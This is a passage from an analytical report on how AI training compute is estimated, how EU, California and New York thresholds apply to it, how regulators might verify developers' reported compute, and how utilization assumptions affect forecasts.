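One is an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours to train. At 50% utilization, that comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOPs, just above the threshold. If utilization were below 46%, the model would fall under the threshold.

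The other is a language model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission estimated its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, the highest of the eight estimates. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, and no other language model in the annex had more than 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the model's utilization would have been about 16%. Because the Commission applied the same utilization to every run, its estimate for this model is probably at least three times too high, unless the hours included work that the token count leaves out. The error has no legal effect, because the threshold is also based on the other models.

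### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

New York repealed and replaced the first version of its RAISE Act, which passed in 2025. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model in the same words as California. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

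| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Work after pretraining | Counts if it adds to capabilities | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count |
| Recomputation | Need not count | No rule in the definitions |
| Method | Any, if accurate within 30% | None in the definitions |

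The state laws have no rule on recomputation, which could leave it unclear whether they cover a model. Suppose a run requires 8 × 10^25 model FLOPs and recomputes its whole forward pass. The chips then execute 1.07 × 10^26 operations. A prosecutor could argue that all of these operations count, while the developer could argue that only the model FLOPs do.

Both states impose most of their duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies of that size probably know their own utilization well, but may still disagree with a state about what to count.

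### Can outsiders tell which models are covered?

Regulators depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect undisclosed runs. In New York, large frontier developers file disclosure statements, and a state office publishes a list of filers. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing or for leaving false information uncorrected.

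In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that one advantage of compute thresholds is that third parties such as cloud providers could verify a developer's compute without seeing trade secrets. They want developers to report both a hardware estimate and an operation count, along with the expected utilization, so that a regulator can compare the two. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But they don't expect full verification to be possible without new legal powers or international agreements.

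Comparing the two estimates works only if the regulator has reliable figures for both. If the company with 4,000 H100s actually achieved 40% utilization, its run took 1.23 × 10^25 FLOPs. By claiming 30%, which wouldn't look suspicious, it could report 9.2 × 10^24 and stay under the European threshold. To make the operation count agree, it would also have to understate its token count or its model's size by the same factor. The Commission can demand records that would expose this, but a journalist or researcher can't.

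Outside estimates leave it unclear whether many models exceed 10^23 FLOPs. When the Commission published its guidelines, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. The uncertain cases made up 39% of the combined list.

Even a well-documented model like Beam can be hard to place above or below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pretraining used a third of that compute, but the compute used for reinforcement learning depends on the length of its rollouts, which is unknown. If Reflection trained once on each of 100 million rollouts averaging about 360,000 tokens, Beam's total would reach the threshold.

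For the largest models, the exact utilization often doesn't matter for judging whether training exceeded a compute threshold. If Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 is correct, the model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs at any average utilization above 11.4% of the BF16 peak. That would contradict an article from the think tank Brookings, which says no current model meets the threshold. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B already came to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs in 2024. The threshold is only 2.6 times that, so the article's claim that it is several orders of magnitude above current models can't be right.

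Outsiders can identify models far above or far below a compute threshold, but the uncertain range is wide. With an uncertainty factor of 3, it runs from a third of the threshold to three times the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024. If a developer's largest runs grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, they would take almost a year and a half to cross that range.

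How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it only selects models for closer examination, as *Beyond Training* recommends, some mistakes near the threshold are tolerable. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below 10^25. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but those near it would be just as hard to classify.

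California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether people outside the company can verify it.

### What chip counts can rule out

A chip count can give an upper limit on a run's compute without any assumption about utilization, because no run can exceed 100% of peak. A developer with fewer than 1,300 H100s can't do 10^25 BF16 operations in 90 days. In FP8, the minimum is 650 chips. Over a year, the minimum is about 320 chips in BF16 and 160 in FP8.

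These limits are reliable, but they rule out very few companies. A regulator could rule out a 90-day FP8 run only if the developer had fewer than 650 H100s, while a real run at 20% utilization would need 6,500. The regulator also has to know about every chip the developer owns or rents. A high chip count proves little, since the company may use most of its chips for experiments or to serve users.

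*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several proposals for international treaties that would restrict computing speed as well as total training compute. Aguirre's would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOPs and computing speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster running at that speed limit would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOPs at full utilization and 290 days at 40%. Miotti's proposal sets the same total but a speed limit ten times lower, so a cluster would need over three years even at full utilization. To enforce the speed limit, inspectors only have to establish which chips exist and how fast they are, but to enforce the limit on total compute, they still need an estimate of utilization or an operation count.

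*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which would let a developer prove that it hasn't secretly trained a large model. The developer shows verified records of all its workloads, and the operations in them have to add up to the capacity of its data centres. If they do, the developer had no capacity left for a secret large run.

Low utilization makes a declared training run difficult to verify. At 40% MFU, a declared run of 10^25 FLOPs occupies chips that could theoretically have done 2.5 × 10^25. The unexplained 1.5 × 10^25 is larger than the run itself, and an inspector has to establish that the chips lost that time to communication, memory and other delays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that recomputation complicates this further, and gives the example of a declared 10^25 FLOPs for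 which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputing the forward pass once would add only a third, so the example implies more repetition than usual. The paper proposes rerunning parts of a declared workload. If a sample takes as long on the same chips as the records show, the low utilization is probably genuine. Readings from the tensor-core counters that Pedersen and colleagues use would also help, but only if the operator can't falsify them.

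Small errors become serious when inspectors have to account for a whole country's chips. Suppose a country has a million H100s. A 90-day run that reaches 10^25 FLOPs at 40% utilization needs 3,250 chips, about 0.3% of the total. If inspectors can account for chip time only to within 1%, three such runs could go unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the same concern, especially for methods such as analog sensors, which measure chip activity only approximately.

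### The effect on forecasts

Forecasts of training compute often extrapolate growth in the number of chips, their speed and the length of runs. Erben and colleagues attribute past growth to these same factors, which don't include utilization. Leaving utilization out of a forecast amounts to assuming that it stays constant.

Suppose the three factors together grow 4.5-fold a year for three years, or 91-fold in total:

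| Utilization over the three years | Actual growth in compute | Constant-utilization forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 40% to 20% | 46-fold | Twice the true value |
| Stays the same | 91-fold | Correct |
| Rises from 20% to 40% | 182-fold | Half the true value |

A wrong utilization assumption distorts a forecast of when a model will pass some threshold less than a forecast of its size. At 4.5-fold growth per year, a factor-of-two error shifts the date by about five and a half months.

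Rising utilization can increase training compute only for a while, because hardly any large run has exceeded 60%. Going from 20% to 60% would triple compute once, equal to about nine months of growth at that rate. But falling utilization has no comparable limit. Beyond the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect runs to become inefficient, an eightfold increase in chips could halve utilization, which would make a forecast that assumes constant utilization too high by a factor of two.

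Which way utilization will move is uncertain, since developers' figures fell in 2026 but NVIDIA's benchmarks improved on newer chips.

New number formats can make a forecast too high even if engineers maintain their BF16 efficiency. At 40% of its BF16 peak, an H100 does about 400 trillion FLOP/s. A forecast that assumes NVIDIA's Rubin will run at 40% of its FP8 peak gives 7,000 trillion per chip, almost 18 times as much. If training on Rubin instead runs at 40% of the BF16 peak, each chip does 1,600 trillion, four times as much as the H100, and the forecast is 4.4 times too high.

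The growth of reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If a company moves from pretraining alone, at 40% utilization, to the half-and-half mixture in the earlier Grok 4 example, its average utilization falls to 25%, even though neither stage has become less efficient. A forecast that still assumed 40% would overstate training compute by a factor of 1.6.
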